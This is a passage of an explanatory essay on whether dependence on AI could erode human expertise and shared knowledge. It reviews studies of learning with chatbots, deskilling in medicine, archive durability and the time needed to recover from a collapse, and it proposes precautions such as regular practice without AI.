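Programmers who no longer post may still be working through the same problems with chatbots, in company chats or in internal documents. Kallel and El Louadi think that no single website's figures can show whether people are sharing less of their reasoning or just sharing it elsewhere.

The public's loss depends on where the reasoning ends up. If a programmer records the fix for a bug in her company's documentation, her colleagues can learn from it but students and competitors can't. If she finds the fix with a chatbot, the AI company may train its next model on the conversation, and the next person with that bug may get a better answer. But the public can't read or correct the conversation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe this as a shift of knowledge from public to private hands, which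 also gives the leading AI companies an advantage over new competitors. But if the chatbot could already have produced the fix without her help, the public may lose very little.

It is harder to tell what the experts who used to write the answers do now. To explain a difficult piece of code to a stranger, an expert first had to organize her own knowledge. When the stranger asks a chatbot instead, the expert never writes that explanation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions. Stack Overflow's data can't show whether they now spend that time teaching junior colleagues or doing something unrelated.

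Han and colleagues note that Reddit saw no comparable decline, so people haven't simply given up on online communities. They may still go there for company and conversation, which a chatbot replaces less well than technical answers. That doesn't show that the missing programming answers have moved to Reddit. Even the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, in its summary of the economists' model, calls the declines on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia only "suggestive evidence" that AI has hindered the building of collective knowledge.

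### Tests of people's own skills

Experiments can directly measure whether a person has learned something, which website statistics can't do. The best known is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They asked 54 adults to write short essays in three sessions over several months. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used no tools. Everyone wore a cap of electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG).

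The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. After the first session, 15 of the 18 couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. The nine who had always used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their connectivity was lower than that of people who had practised writing unaided.

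Stanković and colleagues published a comment questioning the study's small sample, EEG analysis and inconsistent reporting of results. Other critics noted that the comparison in the fourth session was uneven, because the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time and the group without tools had already done so three times. Low connectivity also isn't evidence of damage, because a person who lets a machine write her essay has less to think about and remember, as she would if a friend had written it. Kallel and El Louadi call the study at most weak evidence that people lose the willingness or ability to make an effort.

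A study of doctors in Poland comes closer to measuring deskilling, because these doctors already had the skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their four centers started using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, when they were using AI in some examinations, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it.

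A heavier workload or a different mix of patients probably explains at least part of the fall in adenoma detection without AI. Including examinations with AI, the centers performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Randomized trials generally show that AI helps doctors find adenomas, yet even with AI these doctors found them in only 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found without it before. If AI did cause the whole fall, the doctors were missing adenomas in about 6 more patients out of every 100 after three months, which would be alarmingly quick. The study also didn't test whether the doctors improved again after a few weeks without AI.

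Randomized experiments avoid that problem because chance decides who gets the AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, students reviewed a topic, practised it and then took an exam without notes or AI. During practice, some classes used only their books and notes, some had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others had GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints but not the answer. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes.

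GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent, but its users scored 17 percent lower on the exam than students who had never had AI. Many had just asked for the answer, and they didn't realize they had learned less. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and left exam scores about the same as in the classes without AI. So better design could prevent the harm, but it didn't measurably improve learning. The exam was on the same day as the practice, and students might have learned to use a better tool differently over a few weeks.

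Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect among working programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, two tasks that required a Python library they didn't know. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz they then took without AI, the programmers who had the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

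Programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, did fairly well on the quiz, while those who handed over the whole task did badly. But the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may already have been more curious or capable. The study came from researchers at Anthropic, which has no commercial reason to find that AI harms learning.

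### AI that teaches

Other trials found that AI can make people learn faster. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class in a Harvard physics course. Each of 194 students learned one topic in class and another at home with the tutor. Judging by tests before and after each lesson, they learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. The comparison covered only two lessons, and the students took the final test for each one soon after finishing it.

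World Bank researchers ran a longer trial in Benin City, Nigeria, in 2024. For six weeks, secondary-school students used an AI chatbot under a teacher's guidance in after-school English sessions. Their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with students who weren't in the program, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional time with a teacher.

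AI can also help people teach each other. In a Stanford trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 schoolchildren, an AI system called Tutor CoPilot suggested what tutors might say next. Children whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for children with lower-rated tutors. In Henrich's terms, the AI made copying from a person more accurate, which reduces the number of learners needed to preserve a skill.

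These results are consistent with the ones from Turkey. The Harvard tutor, like GPT Tutor, worked from solutions that teachers had prepared, and it led students through each problem one step at a time. A student with an ordinary chatbot can skip those steps by asking for the answer. AI can therefore increase or reduce what people learn, depending heavily on whether they want the skill or only the result. The best AI teaching so far has also relied on people who already knew the subject.

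### Why Go players got better

People have kept learning the board game Go even though machines now play it far better than they do. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Quality had barely changed for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo's victory. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and those new moves tended to be good.

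Some of the improvement may come from imitating AI. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 moves by professional Go players and found the largest gains early in the game, where players can memorize what an AI recommends. But memorizing good openings is still learning, and players had to choose their own moves once the game left the positions they had studied. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka found that early chess computers also helped players improve when they had few strong human opponents to practise with.

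The main reason to be careful about this comparison is that tournaments ban computer help. A professional who let an AI choose her moves in practice and learned nothing would lose in competition. Spectators also want to watch people play, so a human player can earn a living even though a phone plays better. But most employers want only the result. A company that needs working code has no reason to ban an AI assistant, and may fire a programmer who works more slowly without one.

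Some motivation disappears even in Go. When Lee Sedol retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the best human player, there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated". Others kept training because competitions still rewarded unaided skill. Hospitals and power companies could create a similar reward by regularly testing staff without AI. Airline pilots already do something similar when they practise emergencies in simulators. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because heavy use of autopilot could weaken their skills.

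### From an afternoon to a generation

The experiments support the conclusion that people who let AI do a task for them often learn less from it. This is an important premise of the collapse scenario, but the experiments were short. The Turkish students and the programmers were tested on the same day as the task, and the Polish doctors had used AI for three months. Even Stack Overflow's decline since ChatGPT's release spans less than four years. The scenario requires the loss to continue for decades, across whole professions and most of the world.

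A short experiment can't show whether a loss of skill grows over generations. Suppose AI makes every generation of engineers 17 percent less skilled than it would otherwise have been. If each generation falls short of the same fixed standard, skill drops to 83 percent of its old level and stays there. But if each generation learns only from the one before and loses another 17 percent, skill falls to about 16 percent of its old level after ten generations (0.83¹⁰). Losses compound this way in Henrich's model, but written records, good teaching and examinations make a one-time drop more likely.

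The people in these studies also differ from those who matter most to the scenario. Programmers need no license, and as Han and colleagues point out, their field lacks the institutional protections of medicine or law. Programming could therefore be an early sign of what will happen in other fields, or it could be the worst case. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the engineers who restart power grids. There are few of them, and their employers would be reluctant to assign proper training at random.

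It is probably more dangerous for beginners never to learn a skill than for experts to get out of practice. An expert may recover in weeks, as people do with a language they once spoke well, while a beginner needs years and a teacher. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were learning something new, so it is more direct evidence about this danger than the Polish study. But the experiment covered only an hour with an unfamiliar library, which is a very small part of becoming a programmer.

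### What researchers would need to measure

Researchers would have to follow the same people across platforms to tell whether effort has been lost or has moved elsewhere. They could ask a few thousand programmers for permission to track their writing on Stack Overflow, GitHub, Reddit, company systems and chatbots. If public posts fell but internal documentation grew by a similar amount, the effort would have moved. If writing fell in all of these places, people would be recording less of what they work out. Kallel and El Louadi suggest data-sharing agreements with the companies that hold the private records. They also suggest counting hours of unaided work and decisions made without consulting AI, since some learning leaves no written trace.

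Even a real fall in effort could be harmless if people use the time for something more valuable to others. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the argument that AI drains common knowledge fails if people who save time with AI regularly spend it on harder problems and publish the results. The staggered rollouts they propose for measuring the elasticity of effort could also test this, if researchers followed each team's published work for several years.

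The next thing to measure is how many contributors join and leave, because counting posts or edits could miss a decline for years. A community of 1,000 contributors stays the same size if 200 join and 20 percent leave every year. If only 50 a year join and 20 percent still leave, it shrinks to about 496 after five years and 331 after ten. Total output could hold steady for most of that time if the remaining members worked harder, much as Wikipedia's edits have risen while its registrations have fallen.

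Registrations alone are a poor guide to whether people are still learning and sharing. *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) found that sign-ups at Stack Overflow didn't fall significantly right after ChatGPT's release, and that they stayed below 200,000 a month after June 2023. That is still a large number for a site where far fewer people were asking questions, so many of those who signed up can't have posted anything. Researchers would learn more by counting people who make a first useful contribution, checking how many still contribute two years later, and asking those who stop what they do instead.

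Kallel and El Louadi predict that AI advice will deteriorate as a field's shared knowledge shrinks. So far the opposite has happened in programming. Although far fewer people now post on Stack Overflow, AI systems have become much better at writing code, perhaps because they can learn from private conversations and by running programs and checking the results. If the prediction is right, problems should appear first in advice about programming tools released after 2022, because programmers have written few public answers about them.

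The training of new experts matters most for the collapse scenario and takes the longest to measure. A hospital could record how many colonoscopies each trainee performs without AI before qualifying, then use the same set of recorded examinations to test doctors who trained before AI arrived and doctors who trained after. Power companies could report how many of their engineers have rehearsed a black start by hand, how old those engineers are and how many trainees they have. To learn how long a loss of skill lasts, researchers would also have to take AI away from people who had used it for years and record how long they took to regain the skill, or to learn it for the first time.

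## Would knowledge survive the failure or withdrawal of AI?

Whether losing AI would do lasting harm depends partly on whether people could still do vital work without it. If no experts had kept up their skills, people would have to rely on records of how to do that work. The records would have to survive, and people would have to be able to use them before shortages of water, food and medicine did lasting damage. Failure on any of these points could be disastrous. The records would matter less if enough experts had kept up their skills.

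### Records that need no AI

Much recorded knowledge would survive if every AI company closed tomorrow. Kiwix, a nonprofit, packages Wikipedia for offline use. The English edition with pictures is roughly 100 gigabytes, so it fits on a memory card, and it can be read on an ordinary phone. In 2020 GitHub, the largest site for storing code, copied its active public projects onto 186 reels of archival film and stored the reels in a former coal mine on Svalbard, in the Arctic. Most of the film holds patterns that a computer has to decode, so GitHub added a guide that people can read with a magnifying glass.

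There are also about 2.6 million libraries in the world, and a failure of AI wouldn't destroy any of them. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from global catastrophes in a draft she later posted online, asked how many might survive a nuclear war. About 700,000 are in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of such a war and have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries.

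Those numbers overstate how safe this knowledge is, because most of the world's libraries belong to schools and hold few engineering manuals. Neither these libraries nor Wikipedia would have the wiring diagram of a particular substation or the current settings of its protective equipment. Such documents may exist in only a few copies on the power company's servers, so the records engineers would need most in an emergency could be among the least widely copied.

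Digital records also need upkeep. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 percent of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. The Internet Archive has copies of many lost pages, but a cyberattack took its site offline for several days in October 2024. A common industry standard requires a consumer solid-state drive at the end of its rated life to hold its data for just one year without power. Magnetic tape can last for decades on a shelf, but reading it requires a working tape drive.

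A fire in South Korea showed that a rich and technically advanced state can neglect this upkeep. On September 26, 2025, batteries caught fire at a government data center in Daejeon and knocked out more than 600 online systems. The fire also destroyed G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working files. G-Drive held 858 terabytes and had no outside backup because officials considered it too large to copy. At about $20 a terabyte, the bare disks for a second copy would have cost less than $20,000, although a proper backup system costs much more. The government restored other systems over the following weeks and months, and the country kept running, partly because officials could provide some services by phone and in person.

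### When one cause destroys every copy

Suppose 20 archives each hold a copy of a manual, and each has a 50 percent chance of losing it. If the losses are independent, all 20 copies are lost about once in a million cases (0.5²⁰). If there is also a 1 percent chance of a single event that destroys every copy, such as a virus that reaches all 20 archives because they run the same software, the chance of losing everything rises to about 1 percent, which is about ten thousand times higher.

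Another 20 digital copies on the same software would barely change that figure, but a set of paper copies would greatly reduce it. If the paper copies had a 1 percent chance of all being lost, unrelated to the virus, the chance of losing both sets would be about 1 in 10,000. The best protection is therefore to keep copies that fail for different reasons.

In a separate study of whether a collapse could lead to extinction, Rodriguez applies the same arithmetic to 8 million survivors of a catastrophe living in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all 800 would die out is only about 1 in 3,000. She warns that this understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, suggests that a certain kind of complexity can itself make a society fragile, and that people pay less attention to complex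 failures than to single disasters because complex failures are harder to picture.

AI services have already failed together on a small scale. In November 2025, an oversized configuration file caused an outage at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites. For several hours, many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or its competitor Claude, though nothing was wrong with either model. Switching between the two didn't help, but a model running on a user's own laptop would have kept working.

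### Keeping a model that runs without its maker

An open-weight model is a record that people can question, and its developer can't take back downloaded copies. Its size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes, one with 70 billion takes up 35, and one with a trillion takes up 500.

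Any of these models is easy to store but harder to run. An ordinary laptop can run the smallest, and one or two solar panels could power it. The largest needs a server with several specialized chips. Smaller models generally contain less knowledge and make more mistakes, so a village with a laptop would get much worse advice than a hospital with its own server.

How much a copy would help also depends on why the usual AI services had stopped.

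| Why AI stops | Paper and offline files | Downloaded open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| The owner withdraws it | Usable | Usable |
| War cuts off the supply of new chips | Usable | Usable until the hardware wears out |
| The power fails for weeks | Paper usable; files need a generator or solar panels | Usable only with a generator or solar panels |
| A cyberattack spreads through shared software | Usable if the storage was disconnected | Usable on machines that were disconnected |

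Hardware would limit how long a model could help. Very few factories can make advanced chips, and survivors of a worldwide collapse could not quickly build another. *Knowledge Management*, a 2024 fable on the blog Ribbonfarm, is set long after a collapse. An old robot has four of its 16 processors left and has to shrink its model as they fail. The people who look after it still have their ancestors' written records but can't build a fighter plane, because the necessary tacit knowledge died with the engineers and was never in the robots' training data.

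The fable leaves out an obvious precaution. While the model still worked, people could have it write repair instructions for local equipment, test them, and keep printed copies of the corrected versions.

### Why a manual doesn't make an engineer

Lewis Dartnell wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding technology after a catastrophe. He told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that libraries aren't organized to help people rebuild. They may explain how a modern factory makes something, but not the simpler steps that would let survivors build up to it. For his research he downloaded about 10 gigabytes of documents on simple technologies. He found 80 percent useless and perhaps 5 percent "absolute gold dust."

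Dartnell assumed that survivors would have to start from scratch. A society that had lost only its AI would still have its power stations and pumps, so it would need instructions for operating those machines more than a recipe for making iron. That is an easier problem in most respects, but beginners' mistakes have much worse consequences with modern equipment. A manual might give the highest safe vibration for a turbine, but an experienced operator also recognizes the sound of a failing bearing and knows which alarm tends to go off for no reason. She may never have written this down, just as nobody wrote down parts of the FOGBANK process.

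Rodriguez expects books to work well for the knowledge that matters most to survival, such as hygiene, crop rotation and the fact that germs cause disease. That seems right for many simple treatments. A mixture of clean water, sugar and salt can save a person with severe diarrhea, and someone who reads this can make it the same day. Rodriguez accepts that books would teach much less of the tacit knowledge in medicine and science. Reading about surgery, for example, would not prepare someone to perform it safely.

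She also gives two cases in which a working example didn't preserve a skill. People in the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seagoing canoes. Europeans mostly stopped building in concrete after the Romans, even though the Pantheon was still standing. She thinks modern societies are safer because they have books, but the Romans had books too. The architect Vitruvius described how to mix lime with volcanic ash, and medieval scribes copied his work. Since the recipe survived, reviving concrete must have required something more, such as suitable materials, practised builders and customers who wanted it.

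### How long it takes to replace an expert

In the United States, a doctor typically spends four years in medical school after college and then three to seven years in supervised training at a hospital. An electrical line worker's apprenticeship usually lasts about four years. People who started either kind of training during a crisis could not be ready in time to help.

Training can go faster if experts divide up the work. Early in the Second World War, American industry was short of people who could grind precision lenses, a trade that took about five years to learn. A government program called Training Within Industry separated the routine steps from the difficult ones and gave the routine ones to new workers, who could learn them in months. A power company could do something similar after losing its AI, but only if it still had people who understood the whole job well enough to divide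 it.

A cut in the number of beginners can take years to become visible. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. Interest rates and earlier overhiring may explain part of that, and the study doesn't show that power companies are training fewer engineers. The example below uses invented numbers to show what would happen if they did.

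Suppose a profession has 900 experts. Training takes five years and the career that follows lasts 30 years, so 30 people qualify and 30 retire each year. Employers then cut the number of new trainees from 30 a year to 10. The number of experts stays at 900 for five years, because earlier trainees are still qualifying. After that it falls by 20 a year.

After 20 years there are 600 experts, and employers start taking on 30 trainees a year again. But these trainees need five years to qualify, so the number of experts keeps falling until it reaches 500. It stays there for another decade because the large older generation is still retiring. The profession only returns to 900 experts 55 years after the original cut.

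Employers could shorten the wait by training more people. If each of the 500 remaining experts took one trainee, the profession could double in five years. A profession can therefore recover from a shortage of junior staff while it still has plenty of teachers. In the earlier power grid example, with only eight engineers left, even doubling their number would have taken too long to help.

### Skills that people keep up on purpose

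Airlines show that an industry can automate most of a job and still keep people in practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration has urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and in 2013 it issued a rule that made some of this practice compulsory. The rule followed several crashes, including one near Buffalo in 2009 in which the crew mishandled a stall and 50 people died. By 2019, airlines had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand at very low speed, cope without reliable speed readings and recover from a full stall.

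Practice also has to cover the thinking part of the job. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the plane well by hand, even though many seldom did so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigation step and recognizing when an instrument had failed. The study was small, but it suggests that an exercise without AI should make people diagnose problems as well as carry out a familiar procedure.

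Power companies have similar rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, requires grid operators to have a plan for restarting after a blackout and to train their staff in it every year. At least once every three years, they must also test the power stations that would start first. These rules make the gradual loss of skill in the power-grid example less likely, as long as regulators don't relax them as AI improves.

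A real blackout tested such plans in April 2025, when almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Operators started up hydroelectric stations and drew power from France and Morocco, restoring nearly all of Spain's supply by the next morning. The restart would have been much slower if every neighboring country had also lost power.

An organization can also bring back a skill it has dropped. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars in 2006, when satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill unnecessary. It started again in 2015, partly because of the threat of cyberattacks. The break had lasted less than a decade and other sailors had kept using the method, so the academy didn't have to rediscover it.

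### What happened when people lost access to AI

Italy provided an early test of losing access to AI. On March 31, 2023, its data-protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until April 28. Economists compared programmers in Italy with those in countries that still had access, and their findings differ considerably.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared GitHub activity in Italy with activity in Austria and France. Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. The study's preferred measure of output was the number of new software versions released, which can swing sharply over two days because most programmers don't release a version every day. The study also found that more Italians were looking for ways around the block, so some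 of the recovery may have come from people regaining access.

A larger follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no such general collapse in output. Less experienced programmers briefly produced slightly more and better work after the ban, while experienced ones did less well on routine tasks. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, remained available in Italy throughout, so people who obeyed the ban could still get help from AI.

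*Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that Italian developers of open-source software were 6.4 percent less productive during the ban. After it ended, their productivity did not differ significantly from its level before the ban. The study also found less knowledge sharing and less learning of new skills while ChatGPT was blocked, which is evidence against the claim that AI always weakens both. It found that beginners gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, which conflicts with the follow-up's results for beginners.

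All three studies describe people who could manage without the tool. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it, and nearly every programmer had learned to code without it. A four-week ban could have a very different effect on people who had never worked without AI, but nobody could have tested that in 2023.

Researchers have also studied what happens during unplanned outages. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in American shares fell when ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just released news. Investors had evidently been using it to interpret the news. But the outages were short, and investors can wait an hour for help, unlike emergency room doctors. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries to study how knowledge workers coped with losing access to language models. Diaries can show which tasks people find hard without the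 models, but people who know they will soon have them back can put those tasks off.

Owners have also withdrawn AI from customers. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a company that makes a programming tool. Windsurf, which said it had less than five days' notice, kept operating by buying some access through other suppliers and steering users to competing models. This supports the critics' point about competition, although Windsurf would have had fewer options if the other suppliers had also refused.

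A developer might also have to withdraw a leading model at short notice because it proved unsafe. A hospital that depended on the model would need a fallback even if it trusted the developer completely.

### Rebuilding after a collapse

If a society collapsed, its descendants might recover. Researchers disagree about how long that would take, and their estimates rely heavily on guesswork.

Rodriguez considers a very bad case in which survivors lose industry and farming and have to live by hunting and gathering. Her best guess is that they would return to an industrial society in 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range is 1,000 to 33,000 years. She warns that the draft is out of date and probably substantially wrong in parts. She has since become somewhat more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because of extreme climate change.

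For the best guess, she starts from an estimate that industry would take about 10,000 years to appear after farming if history ran again. She then estimates how much the remains of the old civilization would speed this up. The factors multiply together:

| What survivors inherit | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Materials and machines, less used-up resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
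| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values, such as the scientific method | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the low figures together makes recovery about 3 times as fast, and multiplying the high ones makes it 90 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from institutions and values, which she calls the most speculative part. Without that factor, the best-guess range would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years. She estimates that books make a smaller difference than the debate about archives might suggest.

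Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, relies more on how long past societies took to develop. Jehn estimates about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to build a complex preindustrial state and 500 to industrialize, for a total of about 5,000 years (range 3,400 to 8,500). Jehn considers a return to preindustrial society fairly likely but is unsure whether people would get further.

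The two disagree most about farming. Rodriguez thinks it would return within years if the climate stayed stable, because it arose independently in several places after the last ice age. Jehn points out that modern humans lived for most of their history without farming, so it may be harder to develop than it seems. Rodriguez's survivors could use seeds and books that the first farmers didn't have, so past timescales are a doubtful guide to how long they would take.

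They also disagree about fuel and metal. Jehn worries that people have used up much of the easily reached coal and metal. Dartnell expects oil to be scarce but says that plenty of coal remains near the surface, and that ruined buildings would be a rich source of metal. According to Rodriguez, one surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850. Dartnell doubts that survivors could skip coal and go straight to solar panels, because the panels require extremely pure silicon. Survivors could instead use mirrors to concentrate sunlight and charcoal to smelt metal.

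The researcher Haydn Belfield wrote the chapter on recovery in the essay collection *How Worlds Collapse*. In a comment on a post by the video channel A Happier World, Belfield summarizes its conclusion that permanent collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out. Belfield thinks it is more important to ask which political systems would dominate afterward, since a recovered world could be technically advanced but much crueler than today's. A commenter in a discussion titled *fruit picking as an existential risk* is less reassured, and complains that people who study threats to humanity often treat recovery as almost certain without arguing for it.

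These estimates mostly concern disasters that kill billions of people, such as nuclear war. A failure of AI would start with everyone alive and every road and factory intact. Rodriguez expects that even if a disaster killed half the world's population but left infrastructure undamaged, at least some regions would keep their power, water and food systems running.

An AI failure could also be harder to recover from than Rodriguez's disaster because food could run out sooner. Rodriguez expects leftover supplies to last her survivors between one and ten years, partly because so many people have died. World grain stocks are roughly 30 percent of a year's use, which would last the whole population about 16 weeks, or a tenth of the population about three years. If AI failed and food production stopped everywhere, people would have much less time to relearn anything.

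The other difficulty is the loss of people who remember the old methods. Rodriguez expects recovery to become much harder after everyone who ran the old systems has died. The survivors in her scenario reach that point a lifetime after their disaster, but in the full collapse scenario, society reaches it before the disaster begins. The machines would be undamaged, but nobody alive would ever have run them without AI.

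### Safeguards both sides could accept

People who think collapse is likely and people who think it absurd could agree on several precautions, because most would also help in ordinary emergencies. *When Intelligence Becomes Infrastructure* proposes that hospitals, power companies, banks and governments regularly practise working without their best AI. A hospital could begin safely by having doctors record their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's, while the AI continued to check for mistakes. A power company could practise in a simulator. Both would learn which tasks their staff could no longer do without AI, which would be useful to know even if the only threat were a cyberattack or a broken cable.

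Kaminov's essay also recommends keeping code and procedures in a form that qualified people can understand without AI. A company could test this by giving its manuals to an engineer from another company and asking her to carry out a repair. It should keep the tested manuals on paper and on disconnected storage, and update them whenever it changes the equipment, because outdated settings could be dangerous.

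For AI itself, Kaminov recommends contracts and software that let institutions change suppliers, along with open-weight models they can run themselves. A hospital's reserve model would need its own hardware and backup power, and staff would have to test it before an emergency. These measures would protect against a supplier's bankruptcy or a political dispute, but they can't replace human practice, because a fire or a long power cut could stop the reserve model too.

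Keeping enough people in practice is the most expensive of these precautions, but it may still be cheap for each customer. If a grid company with 10 million customers paid 60 engineers $250,000 a year each to stay trained in manual restarts, it would spend $15 million a year, or $1.50 per customer. Regulators would have to require every company to do this and to train successors. Medical and engineering schools could protect the next generation's skills by having students attempt a diagnosis or design before asking AI for help.

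Preparing for a full collapse is harder to justify to a skeptic, but some of the preparation would be inexpensive. Dartnell supports building collections of practical knowledge in different parts of the world, arranged so that readers could start with simple techniques and move on to harder ones. He also likes the idea of recovery drills, in which a team tries to rebuild important technology using only what survivors would have. A drill with a hundred people would reveal mistakes and missing steps in the instructions, although it couldn't imitate a whole society, which needs thousands of specialists and years of work.

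Dartnell doubts that whole populations would change how they live to guard against such a remote danger. These measures don't require that, since most of the work would fall on a few thousand institutions. Governments could also agree in advance to lend each other engineers, as North American power companies already lend repair crews after storms. That would work only if some countries had kept people who could do the job without the AI that had failed.
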